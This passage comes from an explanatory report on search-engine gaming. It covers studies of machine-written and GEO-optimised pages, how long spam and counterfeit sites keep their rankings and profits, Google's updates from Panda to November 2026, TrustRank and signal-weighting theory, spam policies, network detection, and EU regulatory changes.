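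Publishers can also reword machine-written text to fool detectors that look at wording. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) tried to detect machine-written text from its structure instead. Madler collected 2,250 posts that people had written for company blogs before ChatGPT, turned each into a short brief, and had five language models each write a new post from every brief. Another model answered questions about the structure of all 13,500 posts. The AI posts were more likely than the human ones to state their main point before the first section, contrast a modern method with an outdated one, and end with a summary.

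A classifier using 176 such features scored 97.0 out of 100 on posts from companies it had not seen before, and 96.1 after the models had reworded their posts. The measure gives human and AI posts equal weight. Madler didn't test search results or estimate how common AI writing is, and the classifier isn't ready for that because it wrongly flagged 20 of 290 human posts, about 7%. At that rate, if a tenth of pages were machine-written, people would have written nearly four in ten of the pages it flagged. A stricter threshold should reduce these errors, since the test contained five AI posts for every human one.

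Madler, who runs a company that sells a product for improving visibility in AI-written answers, calls the typical AI post "tidy" and "self-announcing". Neither trait is a fault for readers. Someone in a hurry may prefer an accurate post that gets to the point and ends with a summary.

### Google's results in 2026

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, looked for pages that publishers had altered to get them cited in AI-written answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Part of their study covers ordinary Google results for 1,000 real user queries. They took these results from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which found that ordinary Google results favour popular sites and government or educational institutions more than AI-written answers do.

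Chu and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of texts. The second text in each pair was a version of the first, either rewritten for generative engine optimization (GEO) or only polished by a model, so that the detector would learn to distinguish the two. It flagged 441 of the 5,421 Google results that they could read, or 8.14%. Among results with a stated modification date in 2026, it flagged 13.5%, though only about one page in six gave a usable date.

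The 8% figure is an estimate of one kind of optimisation, and it may be too high or too low. The detector's false-alarm rate was 10.8 percentage points higher on AI-written pages than on human-written ones. If a fifth of Google's results were AI-written and none had been optimised, the detector would still flag at least 2% of all results. It also misses some optimised pages, particularly those that people have edited by hand. Chu and colleagues downloaded the pages in July 2026, months after the lists were made, so some pages may have changed since they ranked. A flagged page is also not necessarily bad, because a seller who describes a product more clearly may be helping shoppers as well as seeking attention. Across the Google results and the sources of AI-written answers, the detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 Wikipedia pages.

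Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used a much larger sample of 55,393 trending queries, run from a location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. The sites on Google's first page had lower credibility scores overall than the sites cited in the AI-written answers shown with them. This doesn't show how many first-page results were low-value, and the score rates whole websites, not individual pages. Someone on a little-known forum who has worn the same headphones for two years may give better advice than a respected magazine. Trending queries are also too different from a list of product categories to show whether Google's results have improved since 2023.

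### Benefit to users

None of these studies measured how much the pages helped the people who searched. Schultheiß and colleagues came closest, but their participants only imagined needing information about a disease. A direct study would start with real searches, have experts compare the top results with the best pages available, and ask the searchers some weeks later whether the advice had worked. For "best headphones", the experts would have to buy and test the products, which would cost far more than TREC's expert judgments, which are expensive even without product testing.

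Comparing a result with the other available pages matters because a poor page in first place does little harm if nothing better exists. If the web has no careful test of anvils, an engine that returns a reworded list of them has not ranked the results badly, although the searcher still learns little. The engine has failed if a good test exists but ranks 40th. The share of affiliate pages or machine-written sites in the results is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

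The studies also don't weight their results by how many people see them. Bevendorff and colleagues gave "best anvils" the same weight as "best headphones", although far more people search for headphones. If low-value pages are concentrated in rare searches, where there are few clicks and faking them is easy, the average search returns better results than the average query in their list. A page in first place also matters more than one in 20th, because many more people will open it.

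Collecting Google's results from outside the company has also become harder recently. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has sent altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing the tracked sites with social media and forums. One tracking company found this on 8% of its result pages, and another put the share between 5% and 20%, depending on the provider. Anyone who repeats these measurements with automated searches will first have to check that people typing the same queries get the same results.

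## How long do the gains from gaming last, and what ends them?

The spam sites that Bevendorff and colleagues found in Google's results rarely stayed there long. Their owners may still have made money, since a page can earn more than it cost before it loses its rank. Some probably had replacements ready.

### Earning back the cost

A publisher can make money even if Google eventually removes every site it builds. Suppose a site costs $500 to build and earns $20 a day while it ranks. It pays for itself in 25 days, so if Google removes it after 40 days, the publisher has made a profit of $300. If the publisher uses a template or a language model to build the same site for $50, it pays for itself in 2.5 days and the profit rises to $750. Nine such sites in a row, which take about a year, would make $2,700 at a build cost of $500 each, or $6,750 at $50 each.

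Faster removal mainly hurts publishers with high costs. If Google halves the lifetime to 20 days, each site earns $400. The $500 site now loses $100, but the $50 site still makes $350. Google would have to remove the $50 site within 2.5 days to make it unprofitable. When a site costs a tenth as much, a search engine has to remove it ten times as fast to eliminate the profit.

Many sites never rank at all, so the ones that do must also cover the cost of the failures. If only one site in ten succeeds, it must last 25 days to break even when each site costs $50 to build, and 250 days when each costs $500. A search engine can therefore make gaming unprofitable by keeping most new sites out, even if it is slow to find the ones that get in.

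Honest work usually takes longer to pay off. Buying twenty pairs of headphones to test costs $2,000, which takes 100 days to recover at $20 a day. A tester who expects rankings to change every few weeks has good reason not to buy the headphones.

### What can end a gain

A search engine can detect a page that breaks its rules, then remove it, rank it lower or attach a warning. The trick still works for pages the engine hasn't found, so their publishers keep earning. The engine can also give the exploited signal less weight, as search engines did with the keywords meta tag. All the pages that relied on the signal then lose their advantage at once, including those that no filter had caught. Pages that didn't game the signal also lose whatever credit they got from it.

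Competition can end a gain even if the search engine does nothing. In the earlier example of four headphones pages, page C reached first place by adding 6 points to its score. Once every page has added 6, C is back in third place, and its owner still has to pay for the links. But C's fall helps searchers only if the publishers of good pages copy the trick. If only other low-value pages copy it, C loses its place to a page that may be no better.

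The gains can also end when readers find nothing useful on a page and leave without buying. The owner then earns no commission, even if the page keeps its rank. A search engine that learns from clicks will also move the page down, without anyone at the company having to notice it. However, a plausible review with invented measurements can still earn commissions and keep its rank.

A whole site can also lose trust. Other publishers may stop linking to it, but most of the damage comes from the search engine lowering its assessment of the site. This can continue after the spam is gone. Google's John Mueller confirmed in December 2026 that a domain's spammy history can cause problems "for a while", even under a new owner, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026). The risk is serious for a newspaper that rents out a section of its site, because its own articles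 could lose readers, whereas the owner of a $50 site can abandon the domain.

### Pages full of advertisements, 2010–11

On 24 February 2011 Google announced a ranking change, which the search industry later called Panda, that was meant to remove low-quality sites. Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) measured its effects in *Fashion Crimes*, using search results they had been collecting since July 2010. They were studying sites that copied or reworded news snippets to attract people to their advertisements. One of these, eworldpost.com, appeared in the results for 549 trending searches. The researchers' screenshot of one of its pages shows only eight words of the article among the advertisements.

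The researchers took their queries from Google's list of trending searches and ran each one every four hours until three days after it left the list. They saved the top 32 results from Google and the top 100 from Yahoo, which by then had the same results as Bing. To find the advertising sites, they sorted a sample by hand and trained software to recognise similar ones from their links and advertisements. They then checked the software's choices and were left with 629 sites.

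| | Before the change | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's top ten results | 3.1% | 0.47% | −85% |
| Share of Yahoo's top ten results | 2.0% | 0.56% | −72% |
| Monthly visits from Google | 3.36 million | 1.79 million | −47% |
| Monthly visits from Yahoo and Bing | 1.30 million | 1.45 million | +11% |
| Estimated monthly revenue | $106,000 | $74,000 | −30% |

The sites lost most of their places in Google's top ten but only about half of their visits from Google, so the places they kept must have brought in more visits than average. Their share of Yahoo's results also fell sharply, although Yahoo had announced no such change. Something other than Google's update may therefore have reduced the number of these sites and caused part of the drop. The later figures for visits cover only 10 March to 24 April, which is too short a period to show whether the sites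 recovered.

The revenue figures are estimates. Moore and colleagues calculated visits from the popularity of each search and the position of each result, then assumed, for example, that 2% of visitors clicked an advertisement worth 97 cents. The largest group of connected sites had 193 members on 155 servers, which they estimated would cost about $21,700 a month at $140 each. If all 629 sites earned the same amount, a 30% loss would have cut this group's monthly revenue from about $32,500 to $22,700, barely enough to pay for the servers. But a few sites got most of the visits, and the owners may also have used the servers for other business, so some owners probably still made a comfortable profit.

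Google had a financial reason to leave these sites alone, because 81% of them showed its advertisements. Visits from Google fell by 41% for sites with Google's advertisements and by 93% for the others. The sites with Google's advertisements lost far more visits in total, about 1.2 million a month, although their smaller percentage fall might look like favouritism. Moore and colleagues concluded that Google cared more about the quality of its results than about this small part of its income.

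The advertising sites did best in less popular searches, appearing for 60% of trending terms that peaked below 1,000 searches a day but only 17% of those that peaked above 100,000. Moore and colleagues suggest that legitimate sites competed more strongly for the more valuable searches. They also warn that taking away advertising income could push some operators towards malware. They estimated that malware sites made about $61,000 a month from trending searches, with far fewer visitors than the advertising sites.

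### Hacked sites, 2011–12

*Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013) follows a network of hacked websites that one operator used to send searchers to scams. The operator's software sent Google's crawler a page filled with trending search terms and links to other hacked sites. It redirected people who clicked on that page in Google's results, usually to a seller of fake antivirus software. Everyone else saw the original site, so owners who checked their pages noticed nothing. This was fraud as well as gaming, but it gave the researchers an unusually good record of how long a manipulated ranking earns money.

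The researchers asked the owners of about 40 hacked sites for a copy of the software before one sent it. They used the copy to find other sites in the network and track them for nine months from October 2011. They had also collected search results every four hours since April 2011, when the network was most active.

The operator worked faster than Google. During a ten-day surge in April 2011, the number of the network's pages in the results for the same searches rose from 374 to 1,089 within 24 hours. Google took more than 48 hours to start countering them. Over those ten days, the network accounted for 58% of the manipulated results the researchers found in trending searches, although it usually had fewer than a thousand hacked sites.

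Each site was useful to the operator for only a short time. Of the 2,128 sites that redirected searchers between April and September 2011, 56% did so for less than a week, and most of the others did so for one to six weeks. The sites stayed hacked for much longer. Of those that owners or hosts eventually cleaned or took offline, more than half had carried the software for over two months. The researchers told nearly 70 owners about the software, and only seven removed it.

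The operator's income fell sharply in the summer of 2011, when the FBI acted against the fake antivirus industry. From July to October, hacked sites from the network still appeared in Google's results, but almost none of them redirected anyone. The operator later tried pirated software, malware and paid clicks, but never returned to the earlier level of activity. Wang and colleagues conclude that cutting off the money was much more effective than cleaning up sites or labelling results. They studied only one network, and their evidence is mainly that the fall in income coincided with the FBI's action. The loss of income also means that some of the short lifetimes reflect the loss of a buyer, not detection by Google.

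A gain can therefore end while the page still ranks. This could also happen to an ordinary affiliate page. If the shop cut its commission from 4% to 1%, the headphones page that earned $800 a month would earn $200 from the same visitors, even if its Google ranking stayed the same.

### Counterfeit shops, 2013–14

Search engines and brands both try to stop sellers of fake designer goods. Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) compared their efforts in *Search + Seizure*. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, they searched Google for 100 terms in each of 16 categories, such as Louis Vuitton or sunglasses, and checked the top 100 results. They found 2.8 million manipulated results, which led through 27,000 websites to 7,484 shops. They traced 58% of these results to 52 campaigns.

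The researchers estimated sales from the shops' order numbers, which ran in sequence. Someone who starts one order on Monday and another a week later can subtract the first order number from the second to see how many orders came in between. The researchers did this with 1,408 test orders at 290 shops. The result is an upper limit on sales, because the shops assigned a number before the customer paid.

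A typical campaign did well for a couple of months. The shortest period that contained at least 60% of a campaign's results averaged 51.3 days. Only 2.5% of the manipulated results carried Google's warning that the site might be hacked. For sites that got a warning during the study, it took between 13 and 32 days on average to appear. The range is wide because the researchers couldn't always tell when the warning was first shown.

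The brands went to court to seize the shops' domain names. Shops seized by one of the brands' two main legal representatives had been in the search results for an average of 58 to 68 days, and those seized by the other for 48 to 56 days. Of the 290 shops the representatives seized during the study, the operators soon replaced 187 by redirecting their existing search results to a new address. This took an average of 7 days in one representative's cases and 15 in the other's. The brands later seized 81 of the replacements.

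The costs favoured the operators. A new domain name cost a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. A fake handbag that sold for $250 might cost $20 to make, so the first sale could pay for dozens of new domains. One fake Chanel shop had 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and took roughly one order for every 151 visits, or about 620 orders. The operators also had to pay for hacking websites, shipping the bags and processing payments, but losing a domain was a small expense by comparison.

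Losing search results did more damage. One large campaign's results dropped sharply in December 2013, its orders slowed soon afterwards, and its shops then stopped processing orders. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages, Google's warnings had deterred customers, or the operators had stopped promoting the pages. Another campaign kept selling steadily in March 2014 with almost no results in the top ten, because it still had hundreds further down. To stop a seller like that, Google would have to push its pages out of the top 100.

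These average lifetimes cover only the sites that somebody caught. The brands seized only 3.9% of the shops, and Google labelled an even smaller share of the results, so the average for all sites could be much longer. None of the three studies followed ordinary product reviews. A list of headphones with invented test results is harder to catch than fraud, so it may keep its rank longer, though it will usually earn less from each visitor.

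### From Panda to March 2024

Google used to explain what a major update was for. When it announced Panda, it said the update targeted sites that add little, copy from others or aren't very useful, and that it affected 11.8% of queries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Date* (2026). Google also warned in 2011 that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest. This gave publishers with good sites a reason not to add poor articles to them.

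Penguin, released in April 2012, targeted artificial links like those that had promoted J.C. Penney. Google said it noticeably affected about 3.1% of English queries. At first Google ran Penguin occasionally, so a site that had lost its rank could wait many months to be reassessed, even if its owner had removed the links. In 2016 Google made Penguin continuous and said it would now discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. Link buyers now find out sooner that they have wasted their money, but they risk less of their existing traffic.

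In March 2024 Google released a core update together with new spam policies on scaled content, expired domains and rented sections of reputable sites. *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the update as running from 5 March to 19 April. Google then said searchers would see 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, compared with the 40% reduction it had expected.

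Google did not publish the measurements behind the 45%, so nobody outside the company can check how it defined such content or which searches it counted. Suppose the figure is right and every low-value site lost 45% of its income. A site that had earned $20 a day would earn $11, so the $500 site would need 45 days to pay for itself instead of 25, and the $50 site would need 4.5 instead of 2.5. Many publishers of $500 sites might give up, while publishers of $50 sites would hardly need to change their plans. In practice, some sites probably lost all their income and others lost none, which would make each new site riskier.

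A one-time reduction also doesn't stop publishers from making new pages. In Bevendorff and colleagues' data, affiliate links in Google's results fell around updates and gradually rose again between them.

### More frequent updates in 2026

Google released at least three spam updates in 2026, compared with one in 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026) lists spam updates in June, August and September, and core updates in March, May and November. The June and August spam updates each took less than three days to roll out, while the September one took almost two weeks.

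Google staff explained the increase at an event for website owners. According to notes by an attendee, John Campbell, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable (2026), they said that there was much more new content than before and that a high percentage of content was spam. They also said that AI was helping them catch more of it, and that scaled content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam. Google filters out 40 billion spam pages a day, a figure it had given before, but this doesn't show how many spam pages get through or how long those last.

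More updates don't necessarily mean shorter lives for low-value pages, because Google may have needed them just to keep up with publishers who were producing pages faster. Google also changes its search engine thousands of times a year and announces only about ten of those changes, according to Search Engine Journal, and it releases smaller core updates without notice. So if a page disappears in July, the spam update in June may not be the cause.

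### What fell in November 2026

The November core update ran from 10 to 24 November. Google described it as a regular update to show more relevant and satisfying content, but did not say what it had changed. Most of what outsiders know about its effects comes from consultants.

Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, published a chart of six sites on which whole sections were quickly losing visibility. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that each section used one template for thousands of pages, with a page for every word, telephone area code or pair of things someone might compare. Most of these pages had little to do with what the companies sold, while the companies' main product pages held their rankings. Ray did not name the sites. She based the chart on estimates from one commercial tracking service and checked the trends in another.

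TJ Digital, an agency that sells SEO, compared click data from Google for 70 of its clients in the first two weeks of the update with the two weeks before. Clicks on blog posts fell by 13%, while clicks on product pages rose by 6% and clicks on category pages by 21%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Core Update Saw Blog Traffic Fall As Store Pages Gained*. Clicks on the blogs of businesses that sell services fell the most, by 21.5%. The posts that lost clicks on these blogs were mostly general explanations, such as articles about health problems on a medical practice's site. Posts that had ranked between sixth and tenth lost about 30% of their clicks, but clicks on posts in the top three barely changed.

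These figures are more detailed than Ray's but are weaker evidence about gaming. A clinic that explains a common illness may be helping its patients, even if many other sites explain it too. Of the 62 blogs with enough traffic to measure, 33 lost clicks and 22 gained them. Google also added a new model to its AI search two days after the update began, which could have changed how people clicked. TJ Digital's founder, TJ Robertson, still blames the update, because most of the pages that lost clicks had also dropped in the rankings.

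It is unclear whether a bad section now harms the rest of a site, as Google warned in 2011. Robertson thinks Google judges a blog as a whole, because posts about a client's own services also fell when most of the blog was general. But on Ray's six sites the main pages were unaffected, and Google's staff said at the event that core updates assess pages, not domains. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, the consultant Dan Taylor (2026) considers his forecast of an update like Panda largely correct, but calls its claim about damage to whole sites the weakest part. If the damage is limited to the section, a company can add thousands of templated pages, get visitors until the next update, and lose only those pages.

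### The sites that didn't fall

Consultants have useful access to their clients' data, but many also earn money from sites that lose traffic. In *Twas The Core Before Core*, Gabe (2026) dates most of the November update's impact to the 13th and 14th, and Gabe's website sells a service called "Algorithm Update Recovery". This doesn't make the dates wrong, but it gives consultants a reason to present a loss of traffic as having a cause that a client can find and fix. One software company published a study of the update's winners and losers within a day or two of the update's launch, and Search Engine Journal notes that the study got the start date wrong and miscounted the year's core updates.

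The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose 100 companies have sections of templated pages, and six of those sections collapse after an update. A consultant who looks for collapsing sections will find six striking examples, and readers may conclude that Google has ended the practice. The other 94 companies have no reason to hire a consultant or tell competitors what still works. To measure the risk, someone would have to list the sections before an update and count how many collapsed afterward.

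Researchers may soon have another chance to try this. On 24 November, the day the last core update finished, Google announced that another would follow in December. It doesn't usually give advance notice of core updates, and it linked the change partly to requirements from the UK's competition regulator. It said the update would improve how its systems understand relevant content and long questions, and affect personalised results. A spokesperson called the update "not imminent", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update* (2026). It had not started by 2 December, when the same site published its *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report*.

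A publisher who launched a $50 site on the day of the announcement, and got it to rank immediately, would have earned back the cost by 27 November. A $500 site would have had to keep its ranking until 19 December to break even.

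## What can a search engine do about gaming, and what does it cost?

Google spent years rewarding pages for their links, then had to penalise publishers for buying them. In 2021 Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, described this as a cycle in which platforms reward a behaviour until businesses get too good at it, then punish them. Paul Haahr, a veteran Google Search engineer, responded that "intent doesn't really matter", because the behaviour appears wherever something rewards it (Search Engine Roundtable, 2021). He expected optimisers to game any signal they come to understand. He thought the damage would be worst when the way people game a signal is far from what it was meant to measure, as when someone buys a link that the engine counts as a sign of good reputation.

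A search engine has several ways to weaken this cycle. All of them cost something, and honest publishers usually pay part of the bill.

### Starting from trusted sites

PageRank gives every page a little credit just for existing, and link farms work by collecting it. TrustRank gives that credit only to sites that a person has checked. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) starts from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so a site that trusted sites link to is probably good too.

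They tried the method on the 31 million sites in AltaVista's index. They first needed seeds, which are trusted sites whose links lead to many others. To find candidates, they ran PageRank with every link reversed, which gives high scores to sites that lead to many others. Many of the top scorers were spam sites that had copied a whole web directory, so they took the top 25,000 and dropped any that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178 that were free of spam and belonged to an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company.

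The researchers then ran PageRank in the normal direction, using Brin and Page's variation in which a bored surfer jumps only to selected pages, here the 178 seeds. Trust spreads from the seeds along links, with each site passing on 85% of its trust, split evenly among its links. If a university has a trust score of 100 and links to 10 sites, each receives 8.5. If one of those sites links to 20 more, each of them receives about 0.36.

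To test the scores, Gyöngyi classified a sample of 748 sites, of which 135 were spam. The researchers then sorted all the sites into groups by score. Almost a fifth of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, but the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. TrustRank was much less useful further down. An engine that accepted only the top ten TrustRank groups would have rejected 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 86% of the sites it accepted would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample.

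New sites lose the most. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they had a trust score of zero unless they were seeds. A new site with original test results for forty pairs of headphones, but no incoming links, would score the same as an isolated link farm, although Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this mattered little because sites without incoming links rank low anyway.

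The choice of seeds also favours some subjects over others. Wu, Goel and Davison show in *Topical TrustRank* that a site's trust score is an average of the scores it would get from each subject's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds in each subject. If 90 seeds are about sport and 10 are about image processing, a sports site will score nine times as much as an image-processing site that is equally well connected within its own subject. A spammer who tricks one sports site into linking to a page might then get that page ranked above honest pages about image processing.

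Wu and colleagues calculated trust separately for each subject and then combined the results. Their best version left up to 43.1% less spam among the top-ranked sites than TrustRank did. The method still can't help a site that nobody links to. They warn that a seed site's domain can expire and pass to a spammer, who would then own a site with one of the highest trust scores.

### Relying less on a signal that people can fake

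An engine can keep using a signal but give it less weight. Frankel and Kartik work out how much less in the model described earlier, where a page's score is its natural score plus whatever gaming adds, and a higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile. In their main example, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and the engine's average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

where β is the weight. The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between pages, and the second is the error from gaming. An engine that ignored the signal altogether would have an error of 1.

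| Weight | Situation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers set the weight from data collected before any gaming, and publishers respond | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Engineers have retuned the weight until it fits the gamed data | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | The engine commits to a lower weight than the data suggest | 0.29 |
| 0.74 | Engineers raise the weight to fit the new, cleaner data | 0.26 |
| 0.74 | Publishers respond to the higher weight | 0.37 |

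An engineer who trusts the original correlation does no better than one who ignores the signal. Repeated retuning brings the error down to 0.32 and stops at a weight of 0.68, where the engineer sees no reason in the data to change it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the engine should set the weight lower still. A small cut barely reduces accuracy, because 0.68 was the best weight for the existing pages, but it immediately makes gaming less profitable and the signal more informative.

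A lower weight is hard to keep because it reduces gaming, which makes the signal more reliable and a higher weight look better. The best weight for the new data is 0.74. Switching to it lowers the error to 0.26 at first, but the error rises to 0.37 once publishers respond. A company that accepts every change that does well in a short test will therefore drift back towards heavier weights. Raters and live experiments can't reveal the later rise in advance, because they only assess pages that exist today.

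The gain from this restraint is fairly small in the example, though it can be much larger when the owners of the worst pages are the best at gaming. The engine must also be large enough that publishers design their pages around it. If a small engine gave links less weight, publishers would still buy them to rank on Google, and the small engine would lose accuracy. With only one signal, a lower weight wouldn't change the order of the results, so a real engine should shift weight from signals that are easy to fake to ones that are hard to fake. Pages with many sincere links would then lose some of the credit they had earned.

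### Keeping the formula secret

Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* explains why the company reveals so little about its ranking. Google says it learned this lesson "the hard way" after its founders published their paper on PageRank and spammers tried to game the engine by paying each other for links.

The history of gaming supports secrecy less strongly than Google suggests. Secret formulas didn't prevent keyword stuffing, and Haahr thinks people have an incentive to create fake links as soon as they know that an engine uses links. Secrecy mainly hides how much each signal affects ranking. A publisher who can't tell whether a hundred links will raise a page by ten places or none may waste money on them, which makes gaming more expensive.

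Secrecy also widens the differences in publishers' ability to game rankings. A company with thousands of pages can change half of them and see how their rankings respond, while someone who runs one headphones site has to guess. In Frankel and Kartik's model, these differences make a signal less informative. If publishing the formula made it twice as easy for everyone to raise a score, but also halved the differences in ability between publishers, the signal would be exactly as informative as before. No major engine has published its full formula, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

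There are other arguments for openness. A rule that rewards product testing can encourage it only if publishers know about the rule. The students copied a planted page about pirates because they could see the ranking but not the formula. Outsiders also need to know what an engine rewards to check whether it treats its commercial rivals fairly. Google's public guidelines for raters are a compromise, since they describe a good page without revealing how software will measure it.

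### Rules about purpose

Google also forbids some practices outright, and its newer rules depend on why a publisher made a page. An older rule covered automatically generated content. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes how that rule stopped working once language models could write fluent text and light editing could disguise its origin. In 2024, Google replaced it with a ban on making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them (Google, *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024).

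Google has never said how many pages are too many, and volume alone doesn't break the rule. A plumbing chain might publish 500 pages, one for each town it serves, and so might a publisher with no connection to the trade. Most publishers don't disclose their purpose, but in November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described an "SEO heist" in which he had taken the list of pages on a rival's site and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Rijo reports that Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December, before the new rule existed.

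A site owner's purpose is easier to infer when the site uses an expired domain, because the domain's history is often public. Google's examples of abuse include casino pages on a former elementary school's site. Google allows people to use an old domain for a new, original site, so reviewers still have to judge whether the new pages are any good.

The rule on site reputation has been the hardest to define. It concerns outside companies' pages on well-known sites, and Google has changed its mind about how much the host's involvement should matter:

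- In March 2024 the rule covered pages that the host published with little or no oversight.
- Later that year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies*, Google defined close involvement as the host producing unique content itself, for instance through its staff or their freelancers.
- In November, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) declared that no amount of involvement by the host would excuse pages that exploit its ranking signals.
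- In the current version, reviewers ask again whether the host gave the pages enough input and oversight to make them part of its site.

These reviewers consider whether the section matches the rest of the site in appearance and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google says no single factor is decisive. It would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils on a business site if the text came from an online marketplace. It would probably not act against a freelancer's cooking section with affiliate links on a news site if the site oversees the section and the freelancer's name is on it.

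Those distinctions are sensible, but the factors are proxies for purpose, and a publisher can game them too. Matching the host's typography and adding an editor's name takes almost no effort. Also, if Haahr is right that rewards produce the same pages whatever anyone intends, a newspaper that sincerely believes in its discount codes may look just like one that rents out its name.

An engine can avoid judging an outside section's purpose by ranking the section as if it were a separate site. Google also does this, and says it isn't a penalty. In the earlier example, a newspaper's name could be worth up to $760 a month to the publisher of a headphones page, and that value disappears once the page has to rank on its own. But Google says a separated section doesn't immediately lose the host's ranking signals, so the publisher can keep profiting for a while.

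### Looking for networks

A spammer with a language model can make every page different, which defeats software that looks for copies. The spammer still has to run the accounts, and Google has described two systems that look for signs that the same party controls several accounts. Both concern video platforms, and Google has not confirmed that it uses either in web search.

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Scalable Cluster Termination System, or S-CTS, terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months, an average of only 2.6 channels per cluster. These totals deserve some caution because Google has released other versions of the work without them. One, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), instead describes an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week.

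The full paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, explains the method. One program uses technical traces and the timing of uploads to group accounts that probably belong to the same operator. Another checks for signs of mass-produced AI content. When a group shows these signs, a language model summarises its videos, and a second stage uses the summaries to assess each channel. The system acts automatically on high scores and sends unclear cases to people.

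Google set a high threshold for automatic action to protect people who use AI for honest work. In tests on two kinds of AI content, about 95% of the channels the system marked as violations did break the rules, but it missed between 17% and 32% of violating channels, which go uncaught unless human reviewers find them. According to the paper, fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. But 1% of 130,000 channels would be 1,300 mistakes, and that rate doesn't count mistakes that owners never appealed.

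The Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE) imitates a human investigation. According to *The Synthetic Gap* (Mathur, Zhao and colleagues), one AI agent studies the links between channels, another studies their behaviour, a third studies their content, and a fourth weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. The content agent also looks for violations of the "spirit" of a policy that existing classifiers would miss. This could close loopholes quickly, but publishers can't easily follow unwritten rules. The paper reports that early deployment sped up investigations but gives no figures. Search Engine Journal (2026) speculated, without evidence, that the systems might be part of Google's September spam update.

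Similar methods could work on websites. The 18 machine-written sites that He and Govindan found sharing one advertising account would be easy to catch this way. To avoid this, their owner could open 18 accounts, though that would take money and effort. Shared traces can also mislead, because thousands of unrelated small businesses use the same website builder, hosting company and AI writing tool.

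### Honest sites that lose their rank

In September 2023 Google updated its helpful content system, which was meant to lower the rankings of sites that wrote mainly for search engines. Many independent publishers lost most of their visitors. One of them, HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers, reported losing about nine-tenths of its Google traffic over the following months. It complained that magazines that showed little sign of real testing now ranked above it.

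Google replied that it tests its changes rigorously and launches them only when they help searchers. In October 2024 it invited about twenty of the affected publishers to its headquarters. According to people who attended, Danny Sullivan, then a spokesman for Google Search, apologised and told them there was nothing wrong with their sites, but could not promise that their traffic would return.

Google and the publishers can both be right, because an update can improve search results overall and still hurt some honest sites. Suppose 1,000 sites review air purifiers, of which 100 test them honestly and 900 are low-value. An update demotes 90% of the low-value sites and, by mistake, 10% of the honest ones. That leaves 90 of each, so the honest share of the remaining sites rises from 10% to 50%. Searchers are much better off, and any test that averages over searches will show it. But ten honest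 publishers have lost most of their income, and others may decide that testing air purifiers is too risky.

Publishers demoted by mistake in an ordinary ranking change have nowhere to appeal. Google notifies a site when a human reviewer penalises it, and the owner can ask for reconsideration. It sends no notice of an ordinary ranking change, which it doesn't regard as a penalty. In March 2024 Google replaced its separate system for judging helpfulness with many signals inside its core ranking, so there is no longer a single system it could reverse to undo a demotion. Some sites, including HouseFresh, regained part of their traffic after a core update that August. Google has not published a count of the sites it thinks it demoted by mistake.

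### What regulators have changed

In complaints to the European Commission, larger publishers argued that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are a normal source of income for newspapers, and that a reviewer at Google could wipe out that income almost overnight. Rijo explains that pages that breach the spam policies can also lose the right to carry Google's advertisements, and that Google rejects advertisements leading to pages it has manually removed from search.

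In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits what the largest technology companies can do. Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reports the Commission's view that the site reputation policy directly affected a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money. Google called the investigation misguided. It could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

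Google gave way on 30 August 2026, when manual penalties under this policy stopped affecting searches in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that the penalties still apply elsewhere, so a page can rank in Berlin but not appear in results in Boston. In these places, Google can still rank an outside section separately from its host. It has also promised European sites quicker replies and fuller reasons when they object, and eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation.

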